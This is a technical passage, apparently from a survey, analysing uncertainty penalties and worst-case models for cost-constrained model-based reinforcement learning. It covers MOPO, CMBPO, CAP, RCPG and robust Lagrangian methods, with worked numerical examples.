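The adversary applies only to cost, because checking a budget, unlike ranking actions, depends on the absolute size of the estimate. The multiplier also responds to the upper bound rather than the plain estimate, so the penalty on cost keeps rising until the bound is within budget.

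## One accurate model with separate error penalties for reward and cost

The joint bounds of the previous section depend on a classifier's estimate of how the model differs from reality. A simpler design trains the model only to be accurate, then estimates how wrong it may still be at each state and action. To account for this possible error, the agent subtracts one penalty from its reward and adds another to its cost. Both penalties can come from the same model.

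### The simulation bound

Let $g$ be either the reward or the cost of a step, and assume it lies between 0 and $g_{\max}$. As before, $p$ is the real dynamics and $q$ is the model. Let the value $V_g(s)$ be the expected discounted sum of $g$ when the policy starts from state $s$ in the real environment.

Now imagine an episode that follows the model for its first $k$ steps and the real dynamics afterwards. With $k = 0$ its expected total is the real one, and as $k$ grows the total approaches the model's prediction. Raising $k$ by one changes a single transition, which now comes from $q$ instead of $p$. The total changes by $\gamma^{k+1}$ times the average of

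$$\Delta_g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}[V_g(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V_g(s')].$$

Adding up these changes gives an exact expression for the model's error:

$$J_g^{\text{model}}(\pi) - J_g^{\text{real}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^{t+1}\,\Delta_g(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this the telescoping lemma in *MOPO*. Their method, model-based offline policy optimization, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset.

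The lemma becomes a bound once we limit $\Delta_g$. The value $V_g$ lies between 0 and $g_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states, and $|\Delta_g|$ is at most this distance times the range of $V_g$. The discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$\bigl|J_g^{\text{model}}(\pi) - J_g^{\text{real}}(\pi)\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, g_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

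where $\varepsilon$ is the (discounted) average total variation distance over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. No step of the argument depends on whether $g$ is a reward or a cost, and Ma and colleagues obtained their cost version by adapting the one for return.

Because the average runs over the model's own trajectories, the agent can pay for the error step by step. Suppose that $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than the total variation distance at that state and action. Then

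$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_q\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t(r_t-\kappa_r u_t)\Bigr], \qquad J_c(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_q\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t(c_t+\kappa_c u_t)\Bigr],$$

with $\kappa_r = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $\kappa_c = \gamma c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Both bounds are valid for any model, as long as $u$ really covers its error. In the one-step crossing the weights are just the ranges, 10 for return and 1 for cost. With $p = 0.6$ and $u = 0.2$ they reproduce the corrected bounds from the first section.

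MOPO applies the first of these penalties and CAP, the method of Ma and colleagues, applies the second.

### How loose the bound is

With $\gamma = 0.99$, costs between 0 and 1, and an average error of 0.001, the gap can be as large as 9.9, on a scale where the highest possible cost is 100. If the budget is 10, a policy with a predicted cost of 5 gets an upper bound of 14.9, so the agent has to reject it.

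*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the gap grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and that errors in the reward function are much less serious. The same is true of errors in the cost function. Misjudging the cost of each step by 0.001 adds only 0.1 to the gap.

A cleverer proof helps less than one might hope. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much of the real and modelled state distributions still overlaps after each step, and derive the tightest bound that depends only on the largest error in any state. When the reward function is known, it is

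$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_{\max})},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance. For an error of 0.01 this gives 49.7, while the simple bound gives 99. But for an error of 0.001 it still gives 9.0.

A cost version of their two-state example shows why no proof can do better. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident, after which every step costs 1, and the model leaves accidents out. It predicts a cost of zero, but the real cost is 9.0. A valid penalty based only on the size of the error has to allow for this case, even if the model's actual mistakes are about something harmless.

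### Weighting the error by what it affects

A tighter correction seems possible because the exact expression above depends on $\Delta_g$, the error in the predicted *value* of the next state, which can be small even when the error in the predicted state is large. If the cost values of all possible next states lie within 2 of each other, an error of 0.001 can change the total cost by about 0.2 instead of 9.9.

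This gain requires giving up a common error measure, because $V_r$ and $V_c$ are different functions. To see this, consider version C of the crossing, in which a successful attempt is either clean or damaging. Both return 10, but a damaging success has cost 1, while a clean success and a failure have cost 0.

| Version C | Clean success | Damaging success | Failure | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
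| Reality | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance is 0.5. With the general penalties, the return bound is 2 and the cost bound is 0.6. The value-weighted error is zero for reward and 0.5 for cost, so the bounds become 7 and 0.6, both exact. If the agent had also used the reward's error measure for cost, it would have added nothing to the predicted cost of 0.1 and approved a crossing that is over budget.

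The agent doesn't know $V_r$ and $V_c$, because they are values in the real environment. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the unknown function with the worst one in some class. If the class contains every bounded function, the result is again total variation. If values change only gradually from state to state, a distance between predicted states is enough, but they note that this assumption generally can't be verified in the offline setting. It looks especially doubtful for cost, since a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a collision.

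### What the multiplier does to the penalty

If the agent handles its budget through a Lagrangian, the two penalties end up in one reward:

$$(r-\kappa_r u) - \lambda(c+\kappa_c u) = r - \lambda c - (\kappa_r + \lambda\kappa_c)\,u.$$

The weight on $u$, $\kappa_r + \lambda\kappa_c$, therefore has to grow with $\lambda$, and a constant weight tuned at one value of $\lambda$ will be wrong when $\lambda$ changes. For example, with $\kappa_r = \kappa_c = 1$ (the formulas above give 99 each when $\gamma = 0.99$ and both signals reach 1), the weight should be 2 at $\lambda = 1$ and 21 at $\lambda = 20$. If it stays at 2 when $\lambda = 20$, the reward penalty uses 1 and leaves 1 for the cost penalty, so the effective $\kappa_c$ is $1/20 = 0.05$.

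In the crossing, with weights of 10 and 1, the correct total at $\lambda = 1$ is 11. If it stays at 11 until $\lambda = 20$, the effective $\kappa_c$ is again 0.05. In version B, the model with $p = 0.6$ predicts a cost of 0.4. The full penalty raises this to 0.6, so the agent rejects the crossing. The weakened penalty raises it only to 0.41, so the agent accepts the crossing, although the real cost would be 0.55 if the true probability were 0.45.

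The protection is weakest when the agent most needs it, because $\lambda$ is high when cost has been exceeding the budget. The opposite mistake, keeping the total at 21 while $\lambda$ falls to zero, is only wasteful. It penalises the reward 21 times too heavily.

One remedy is to learn the penalised reward and the penalised cost separately and combine them only when updating the policy, using the current $\lambda$. Another is to divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The right weight on $u$ then always lies between $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_c$, and is constant if they are equal. Either way, the rule that adjusts $\lambda$ must also use the penalised cost, just as the multiplier in COptiDICE responds to the upper bound.

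### Estimating the error in practice

All of this assumes that the agent has a valid $u$. Nobody has one for a neural network, so MOPO uses a heuristic. It trains an ensemble, a set of networks fitted separately to the same data. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and $u$ is the largest predicted spread. Yu and colleagues say that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they let the user choose its weight.

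The spread can differ from the error. A perfect model of the crossing would still predict a spread of 0.46, the standard deviation of an event with probability 0.7, and would be penalized despite having no error. Networks that all make the same error with high confidence would receive almost no penalty.

With a valid $u$, the agent's return would be at least that of any other policy minus twice that policy's total penalty. The policy that gathered the data should have a small penalty, so the agent should at least match it, but in practice it sometimes doesn't. On a dataset that mixed expert and mediocre runs of a simulated hopping robot, MOPO scored 23.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The same method without a penalty scored 56.0, and plain imitation of the data scored 111.9. On the corresponding data for a running robot, though, the penalty raised the score from 9.7 to 63.3. *Reinforcement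 Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance that is in its dataset.

### Limiting the model's influence: CMBPO

Two methods from 2021 applied these ideas to constrained problems. The first is constrained model-based policy optimization (CMBPO), Zanger and colleagues' method from the first section. Because the model predicts only the change in cost, the error margin is zero when the policy doesn't change, however inaccurate the model is.

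The margin grows quickly for larger policy changes. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$, that the total variation distance is 0.01 between the new and old policies and 0.001 between the model and reality, and that the largest one-step inconsistency in the model's cost values is 1. The margin is then 4.8, and would still be 4.0 with a perfect model.

The algorithm that Zanger and colleagues ran omits the margin. It checks whether the measured cost plus the predicted change is within budget, and separately limits how far the policy may move and how far the model may err. It estimates the model's error as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of an ensemble's networks. When this rises, the algorithm mixes more real data into the training batch. It also ends a simulated trajectory once the accumulated disagreement reaches a limit. Both steps reduce the influence of a bad model,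 but neither adds anything to the predicted cost, so the prediction isn't an upper bound.

They tested it on three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot running between walls that it could knock over, a two-legged robot running behind a moving obstacle, and the four-legged robot running in a circle inside a safe corridor. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, that each method accumulated before it found a policy that met the budget and reached the target return.

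| Task (target return) | CMBPO | Best model-free method | Worst model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls (2,500) | 18 | 385 | 527 |
| Moving obstacle (3,000) | 58 | 100 | 515 |
| Circle (2,000) | 107 | 1,548 | 2,395 |

The saving comes mostly from needing fewer real steps. During training, CMBPO kept to the budget slightly less consistently than the other constrained methods, and the comparison uses four runs of CMBPO and two of each competitor. The method also did poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, a suite of navigation tasks. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to partial observability and strongly correlated state variables.

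### A cost penalty that adapts: CAP

Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), by Ma and colleagues, does penalise the predicted cost, but leaves the reward alone. For problems small enough to list every state, they prove that a penalty based on visit counts keeps every policy safe throughout training, with high probability. The penalty uses

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4K|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}},$$

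where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $K$ is the number of training rounds and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure.

This bound is far too cautious to use. The paper's own test was a grid world with 64 states, 4 actions and 30 rounds of 500 steps, which allows an average of 59 tries of each action in each state. With $\delta = 0.05$, the agent has to try an action 107 times in a state before $u$ falls below 1, the largest value a total variation distance can have.

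So CAP replaces the formula with $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, or in larger problems with $\kappa$ times a measure of spread or disagreement in an ensemble, and adjusts $\kappa$ after every episode:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. This has the form of the usual rule for the multiplier, but the cost in it is real, so an optimistic model cannot talk the penalty down. CAP has no multiplier, and so escapes the problem of a weight that must follow $\lambda$. Its planner samples many action sequences in the model. If enough of them meet the penalised budget it keeps those with the highest reward, and otherwise it keeps those with the lowest cost.

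In 100 random grid worlds, the adaptive version never broke the constraint, while the version without a penalty broke it in about 10 of 30 rounds. Ma and colleagues take this to confirm their theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover a penalty that can shrink.

The two larger tasks were controlling a running robot with a speed limit and driving a racing car, seen in an overhead image, without ever skidding. The table compares the adaptive weight with fixed weights.

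| κ | Robot: return | Robot: cost (limit 152) | Robot: episodes over limit (of 100) | Car: return | Car: cost (limit 0) | Car: episodes over limit (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |

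A standard Lagrangian method without a model needed ten times as many steps to reach a similar return with the robot (1,437), and it exceeded the limit in 108 episodes along the way. Among the fixed weights, $\kappa = 1$ was safer on both tasks. Adapting the weight gave a third more return with the robot, but also 1.7 violations.

The rule raises $\kappa$ only after an episode goes over budget, and lowers it after every episode that stays under, whether or not the model has improved. It also estimates expected cost from a single episode, which may have stayed under budget by luck. As a result, the policy's real cost settles near the budget, but there is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on it.

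For the car, the budget is zero, so the rule can raise $\kappa$ but never lower it. The cost is also either 0 or 1, so CAP adds the penalty to a cost classifier's score and then rounds the result to 0 or 1. The penalised cost of a step therefore never exceeds 1, although the theorem may require a larger value.

### Later methods and the offline case

Wendl and colleagues' 2026 method, described in the first section, still penalises cost for uncertainty, as CAP did. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tightening the constraint in this way is often too conservative, and that replacing an intractable worst case with a heuristic loses the guarantee. They instead enforce the budget in each of a finite number of sampled models.

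Offline learning is harder for this family of methods, because CAP's rule needs real costs after every episode and a fixed dataset can't supply them for a new policy. Ma and colleagues left the offline case to future work. The designer has to fix $\kappa_c$ in advance and won't find out if it is too low until the policy is running. Wei and colleagues describe an offline method, AMPL, which estimates the penalty with a classifier and beat MOPO on most of the standard datasets, but its bound covers only return. COptiDICE, from the previous section, bounds cost offline without a dynamics model.

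### Models that predict only what the reward needs

The model described so far is meant to predict everything, but a network of limited size can't, and its capacity is wasted if most of what it predicts has no effect on the return. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues for using that capacity to predict what planning needs. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman updates for those policies and functions. A Bellman update computes the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Grimm counts MuZero, a game-playing system, among the successes of this principle.

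Safety depends on which functions are in the set. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes it as an advantage that such models can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task. If the task is defined by reward alone, they may also leave out the hazard. The model in version C is value equivalent to reality for reward, but it predicts a cost of 0.1 where the real cost is 0.6. A model of the driverless car trained only to predict fares could leave out traffic lights if running them rarely affected the fare.

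A model can predict return perfectly and still be very far from the real environment in total variation. A general penalty based on that distance then lowers the return bound until it is useless, as in version C, where the bound fell from 7 to 2. A penalty weighted by reward values keeps the return bound tight, but cost still needs a separate penalty.

The training target therefore has to include cost, and it should keep cost separate from return. Suppose the designer trains the model to match only the combined value, return minus $\lambda$ times cost. In version C with $\lambda = 10$, the real combined value is $7 - 6 = 1$. A model that assigns probability 0.1 to a clean success, 0 to a damaging one and 0.9 to failure also has a combined value of 1, but it predicts a return of 1 and a cost of 0. The multiplier $\lambda$ then falls because the predicted cost is under budget. At $\lambda =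 5$ the real combined value is 4 and the model's is still 1, so the two no longer match. Requiring the model to match return and cost separately rules out this error.

The designer could widen the set of functions further. Wei and colleagues describe a training loss that uses the worst-case value function in a class, since the true one is unknown. If the class contains the plausible value functions for both reward and cost, the model has to keep the features that matter to either. If it contains every bounded function, the model has to match the full dynamics and can no longer leave out irrelevant features.

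*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) drops the simulation and trains a network to predict the final reward directly. For a task of $H$ steps with a final reward between 0 and 1, a simulation can add as much as $H$ times its error per step, so an error of 0.001 per step can make the bound useless after a thousand steps. The direct predictor has only its own error, and choosing the option with the highest predicted reward loses at most twice that error. If a network predicted cost directly, its prediction plus its largest error would likewise be a valid upper bound, with no factor for the length of the task. But this would have to be a second network trained on costs, because the reward predictor produces no simulated trajectory in which to count hazards.

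## One worst-case model chosen for the reward or for the cost

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* introduces Robust Constrained Policy Gradient (RCPG), which uses a single worst-case model instead of the previous section's penalties. The designer chooses whether that model is the worst for return or for cost, and the agent uses it to predict both.

### How RCPG finds a worst-case model

RCPG starts from an estimated model $\bar p$. For each state and action, its uncertainty set contains every distribution over next states within a fixed L1 distance of the estimate:

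$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \Bigl\{\,p : \sum_{s'} |p(s') - \bar p(s')| \le \psi \Bigr\}.$$

The L1 distance sums the absolute differences in probability, so it is twice the total variation distance. The crossing's success probabilities, from 0.4 to 0.8, form a set of this kind with centre 0.6 and radius $\psi = 0.4$.

The radius shrinks as data accumulate. If the agent has tried an action $n$ times in a state, the formula is

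$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^{|\mathcal{S}|}\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}},$$

and all the sets together then contain the real dynamics with probability at least $1-\delta$. In a grid of 25 cells with four actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the agent needs 303 tries of each action in each cell to bring the radius down to 0.4. If it knows that a move can only end in the same cell or one of its four neighbours, as in the grid experiments of *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, 130 tries are enough. The experiments in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* set $\delta$ to 0.9 and describe it as the confidence level. In this formula, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, so 0.9 would guarantee a confidence of only 10 per cent.

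Finding the worst distribution in the set is known as the inner problem. Moving a small probability $\epsilon$ from one next state to another changes the expected value by $\epsilon$ times the difference between their values. The L1 limit restricts only the total amount moved, to $\psi/2$, and not where it goes. To lower the expected return as far as possible, the agent should therefore take probability from the best next states and give it all to the worst one. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, set this out as an algorithm:

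1. Sort the next states by value.
2. Add $\psi/2$ to the probability of the lowest-value state, up to a maximum of 1.
3. Remove the same amount from the highest-value state, and go on to the next highest if that state runs out.

Sorting takes little compute. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) solves such problems in little more time than an ordinary update takes, and many orders of magnitude faster than a general linear-programming solver.

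RCPG draws each simulated next state from the shifted distribution, so whole episodes come from the worst-case model. For the cost-worst model, it sorts states by cost value and moves probability towards the state with the highest value. The 2020 algorithm minimises its objective, so the worst case is a maximum, but the printed version takes a minimum. Anyone implementing it should check the direction of the shift. The 2021 version, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs*, maximises reward, so the minimum is correct there.

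### Three next states

Suppose an action leads to one of three next states, with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their return values are 10, 6 and 0, and their cost values are 4, 1 and 0. The L1 radius is 0.4, so the agent can move up to 0.2 of probability between the states.

| Model | Probabilities | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Return-worst | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
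| Cost-worst | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 8.8 | 3.1 |

The first state has the highest return and the highest cost. The model that is worst for return makes this state less likely, which lowers the return by 2 but also lowers the cost by 0.8. The model that is worst for cost makes it more likely, which raises both.

In this example, return and cost rank the three states in the same order, so the return-worst model predicts the lowest cost of any model in the set, 1.5. That is a valid lower bound on cost, but a budget check needs an upper bound. For the same reason, 8.8 is the highest return in the set.

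Because the shift depends only on the order of the values, a small error in one value can send the probability to the wrong state. If the agent misjudged the second state's return value as slightly below 0, it would move the 0.2 there instead of to the third state. Its simulated episodes would then average a return of 6.0, although the set still contains a model with a return of 4.8. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient* adds that a state wrongly rated as the worst receives extra probability from every state and action, so the simulated dynamics can change abruptly during training.

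### The argument for keeping only one model

The Lagrangian of a robust constrained problem contains two separate worst cases, the lowest return and the highest cost. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* derives both and then drops one. It argues that the same trajectory produces both the reward and the cost in reality, so the designer can choose one of the two worst-case models, depending on whether return or cost matters more, and use it for both.

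The real environment does have only one set of dynamics, and in the three-state example no single model gives both a return of 4.8 and a cost of 3.1. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the agent doesn't know which dynamics are real. The budget has to hold if the real dynamics are the cost-worst ones, even though the return would then be high.

The 2021 version acknowledges that the two worst-case models differ and suggests choosing whichever gives the higher objective value while satisfying the constraint. In the three-state example with a budget of 2, only the return-worst model satisfies the constraint. The rule would therefore select that model and make the policy look safe, although the policy's cost is 2.3 under the estimated dynamics and could be as high as 3.1.

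The same substitution affects the multiplier $\lambda$. The derivation updates $\lambda$ with the cost-worst model, but the printed algorithm updates $\lambda$ from the episodes it has already simulated. If those come from the return-worst model, the cost appears to be 0.5 under budget and $\lambda$ falls. A large initial $\lambda$ makes the prediction worse. At $\lambda = 10$, the Lagrangian is 9.8 in the return-worst model and 3.8 under the estimated dynamics, because the understated cost is multiplied by ten.

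Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that the worst dynamics for reward and for cost can differ. They object that RCPG's gradient ignores how the worst-case model changes with the policy. This objection looks too strong when the worst-case model is unique and the agent computes it exactly, because by Danskin's theorem the gradient of the minimum is then the gradient with the minimising model held fixed. However, the theorem covers only the quantity for which the model is the worst. If the model is the worst for return, the cost part of the update reduces the cost in that model, which may do little to reduce the highest cost across the set of models.

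### Rectangularity

In a longer task, the value of each next state depends on what the worst-case model does afterwards. The agent can still solve the problem one state at a time if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the dynamics of each state and action can vary independently of all the others. The worst-case return values then satisfy

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Bigl[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s')\Bigr].$$

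In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) explains this by imagining an adversary who chooses the dynamics in each state, much as an agent chooses an action. Finding the worst-case model becomes an ordinary decision problem for the adversary. One model is then the worst from every starting state, and a model has this property exactly when it attains the minimum in every state. Suilen and colleagues note that without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on large problems.

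A rectangular set gives a looser bound. Suppose that a drone flies out and back in a steady wind that hinders one leg and helps the other. The outward leg is on time with probability $p$ and the homeward leg with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and each leg on time earns 10. The return is 10 for every $p$. But a rectangular set allows the wind to change between the legs, with $p = 0.4$ on the way out and $p = 0.8$ on the way home, so the worst-case return is $4 + 2 = 6$. The bound is still valid because the rectangular set includes every steady wind.

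### When one model is the worst for both

Rectangularity also gives a test for whether one model is enough. The test uses the return value and cost value of every state, both computed in the return-worst model. Suppose that, among the next states the set allows for each state and action, a higher return value never goes with a higher cost value, and equal return values go with equal cost values. Then the states that lose probability in the return-worst model have the lowest cost values and the state that gains it has the highest, so the same shift minimises return and maximises cost. Because this holds for every state and action, Grand-Clément's criterion, applied to cost with the sign reversed, shows that the return-worst model is also the cost-worst one.

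For L1 sets, the same model gives the lowest return and the highest cost if return and cost rank next states in opposite orders everywhere, whatever the sizes of the values. If the cost values in the three-state example were 0, 3 and 4 instead of 4, 1 and 0, the model with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would give both the lowest return, 4.8, and the highest cost, 2.5. The condition is stronger than necessary, because the states whose probabilities stay the same could rank in any order. When the condition holds, RCPG's replacement of two models with one is exact.

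The condition explains why the model with $p = 0.4$ bounded both the return and the cost in version B of the crossing but not in version A, where success has the higher return and the higher cost.

### Why KL sets need more than the right order

A designer can also define the uncertainty set by a limit $\rho$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the candidate model from the estimated one. The return-worst model minimises the expected return value $V_r$ within this limit. If we attach a multiplier $\tau$ to the limit and set the derivative to zero, we get

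$$p(s') \propto \bar p(s')\,e^{-V_r(s')/\tau},$$

with $\tau$ adjusted until the divergence equals $\rho$. This is the exponential weighting behind the exponential cost bound discussed earlier. Every next state now changes in probability by an amount that depends on the size of its value. The cost-worst model has the same form with $e^{V_c(s')/\tau'}$, where $V_c$ is the cost value.

The two models coincide if cost value is a decreasing linear function of return value, $V_c = a - bV_r$ with $b > 0$. Setting $\tau' = b\tau$ makes the exponents equal up to a constant, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The numbers $a$ and $b$ can differ between state-action pairs.

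Opposite orders are not enough. With return values 10, 6 and 0, cost values 0, 3 and 4, and $\rho = 0.1$, the two models differ:

| Model in the KL set | Probabilities | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-worst | 0.32, 0.30, 0.38 | 5.01 | 2.41 |
| Cost-worst | 0.29, 0.38, 0.33 | 5.16 | 2.47 |

The cost under the return-worst model is 0.06 below the highest cost, so checking with that model would wrongly certify a budget of 2.45. If the middle state's cost value were 1.6 instead of 3, the relation would be linear and one model would be the worst case for both return and cost. With only two possible outcomes, as in the crossing, any decreasing relation is linear.

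KL sets have another weakness for safety. If the estimated model gives a next state zero probability, so does every model in the set, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. A hazard that the estimate rules out is therefore impossible even in the cost-worst model. With an L1 set, a model in the set can give that hazard a probability of up to $\psi/2$.

### A shop where the condition holds, and where it fails

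Both *Robust Constrained-MDPs* and *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient* use an inventory management test in which a shop orders stock each day to meet random demand. In the second paper, an item costs 2.49 and sells for 3.99, and the constraint restricts how far orders exceed a purchasing limit. The reward counts expected sales, so stock that disappears faster than expected, as if it had spoiled, brings in no extra money.

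Suppose the policy always refills the shop to 14 items and the purchasing limit is 6. Each leftover item saves about 2.5 on the next order and, as long as the order is above the limit, lowers the cost by 1. Leftovers have no later effect because the shop holds 14 items after every order. Fewer leftovers therefore mean a lower return and a cost at least as high, so the condition holds and one L1 model bounds both the return and the cost.

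This depends on details of the cost. In the paper's experiments, the limit is higher when two or fewer items are left. If the limit is 10 then and 6 otherwise, an empty shop exceeds its limit by 4 and a shop with three items by 5. The return-worst model then moves probability towards an empty shop, while the cost-worst model moves it towards a shop with three items.

Now suppose the stock is flammable and the cost counts the items left in the shop overnight. The policy and rewards are unchanged, but leftover items now raise both return and cost. In the worst-case model for return, the stock disappears, so the model predicts a nearly empty, safe shop.

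### What each choice still guarantees

If the set of models contains the real dynamics, the model with the lowest return gives a lower bound on the real return, as *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states. Likewise, the model with the highest cost gives an upper bound on the real cost. But the lowest-return model can underestimate cost, and the highest-cost model can overestimate return.

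The two mistakes have different consequences. Suppose the agent has a budget of 2 and can take either the three-state action or a safe alternative with zero cost and a return of 4.5. An agent using the return-worst model prefers the three-state action because the model predicts a return of 4.8 and a cost of 1.5. Under the estimated dynamics, the cost is 2.3, so the agent exceeds the budget. An agent using the cost-worst model rejects the action.

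When the budget is 3.5 and the alternative returns 8, an agent using the cost-worst model prefers the three-state action because that model predicts a return of 8.8. This is a bad choice, since the action earns only 6.8 under the estimated dynamics, but its cost can't exceed 3.1 under any model in the set.

The cost-worst model is therefore the safer choice when the budget matters most and the ordering condition is in doubt, but it doesn't always perform better. When *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient* compared the two choices, neither scored higher on every task. The original 2020 experiment doesn't show which choice keeps to the budget, because it reports the trained policies' returns but not their constraint costs.

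## One worst-case model chosen for the Lagrangian

RCPG makes the designer choose between the worst model for return and the worst model for cost. David Bossens removes this choice in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Since the policy maximises the Lagrangian, he uses the model in the uncertainty set that makes the Lagrangian lowest:

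$$p^-(\pi,\lambda) = \arg\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\bigl[J_p(\pi) - \lambda J_{c,p}(\pi)\bigr],$$

where $J_p$ and $J_{c,p}$ are the return and cost under model $p$. The remaining term of the Lagrangian, $\lambda d$, is the same for every model and doesn't affect the choice. The agent still predicts return and cost with one model, but that model now depends on $\lambda$.

### Finding the model by sorting

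The simpler of Bossens's two algorithms, RCPG with Robust Lagrangian, changes only how RCPG sorts the next states. It sorts them by return value minus $\lambda$ times cost value, and moves probability from the highest to the lowest. Reward and cost share a discount factor, so $r - \lambda c$ can be treated as an ordinary reward, and the usual policy gradient still applies.

In the three-state example, the return values were 10, 6 and 0 and the cost values 4, 1 and 0. At $\lambda = 3$ the combined values are −2, 3 and 0. The state with the highest return is now the worst because of its high cost. Moving 0.2 of probability from the second state to this one gives a model with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which is neither the return-worst nor the cost-worst model. Its Lagrangian, leaving out $\lambda d$, is −1.1, compared with 0.3 for the return-worst model and −0.5 for the cost-worst model.

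Other values of $\lambda$ select other models:

| Multiplier | Worst model for the Lagrangian | Predicted return | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.33 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.33 to 2.5 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 to 6 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| above 6 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 8.8 | 3.1 |

For a fixed policy, the predicted cost never falls as $\lambda$ rises, because a larger weight on cost favours models with higher cost. The predicted return rises too. Only the top row gives a lower bound on return across the models in the set, and only the bottom row gives an upper bound on cost. At $\lambda = 3$ the model gives neither bound. Its predicted cost is 2.9, so the policy would pass a budget of 3 even though the real cost could be 3.1.

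### Finding the model with an adversary

Bossens gives two reasons for not using the exact worst case from the start. It may be too hard for an untrained policy to learn anything from, and sorting causes the abrupt changes in the dynamics mentioned earlier. His other algorithm, Adversarial RCPG, replaces the sorting with a neural network, the adversary, which takes a state and an action and outputs probabilities for the next state. Training goes as follows:

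1. Fit the adversary to the estimated model.
2. Simulate an episode in which the policy picks the actions and the adversary picks the next states.
3. Update the policy to raise the Lagrangian, and update $\lambda$ with the cost of that episode.
4. Update the adversary to lower the Lagrangian, with a penalty for moving further from the estimated model than the L1 limit allows.

The adversary's gradient has the same form as a policy gradient. It makes a next state less likely in proportion to that state's combined value.

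The penalty in step 4 has its own multiplier, which all states and actions share so that the method can scale. The agent computes the gradient of this penalty on randomly drawn states and actions, not on those in the simulated episode. Otherwise the adversary could reduce the penalty by steering episodes towards states where it had changed little, while still breaking the limit elsewhere. Bossens reports that the limit held in practice.

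A partly trained adversary doesn't give a valid bound. In version A of the crossing at $\lambda = 5$, an adversary that starts from the middle of the interval, $p = 0.6$, predicts a Lagrangian of 3, again without the constant. If the true probability were 0.45, the real value would be only 2.25. The prediction is a lower bound for every model in the set only once the adversary reaches $p = 0.4$.

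### What the worst-case Lagrangian bounds

If the uncertainty set contains the real dynamics, then for every policy and every $\lambda \ge 0$

$$\min_p J_p - \lambda \max_p J_{c,p} \;\le\; \min_p\bigl[J_p - \lambda J_{c,p}\bigr] \;\le\; J^{\text{real}} - \lambda J_c^{\text{real}}.$$

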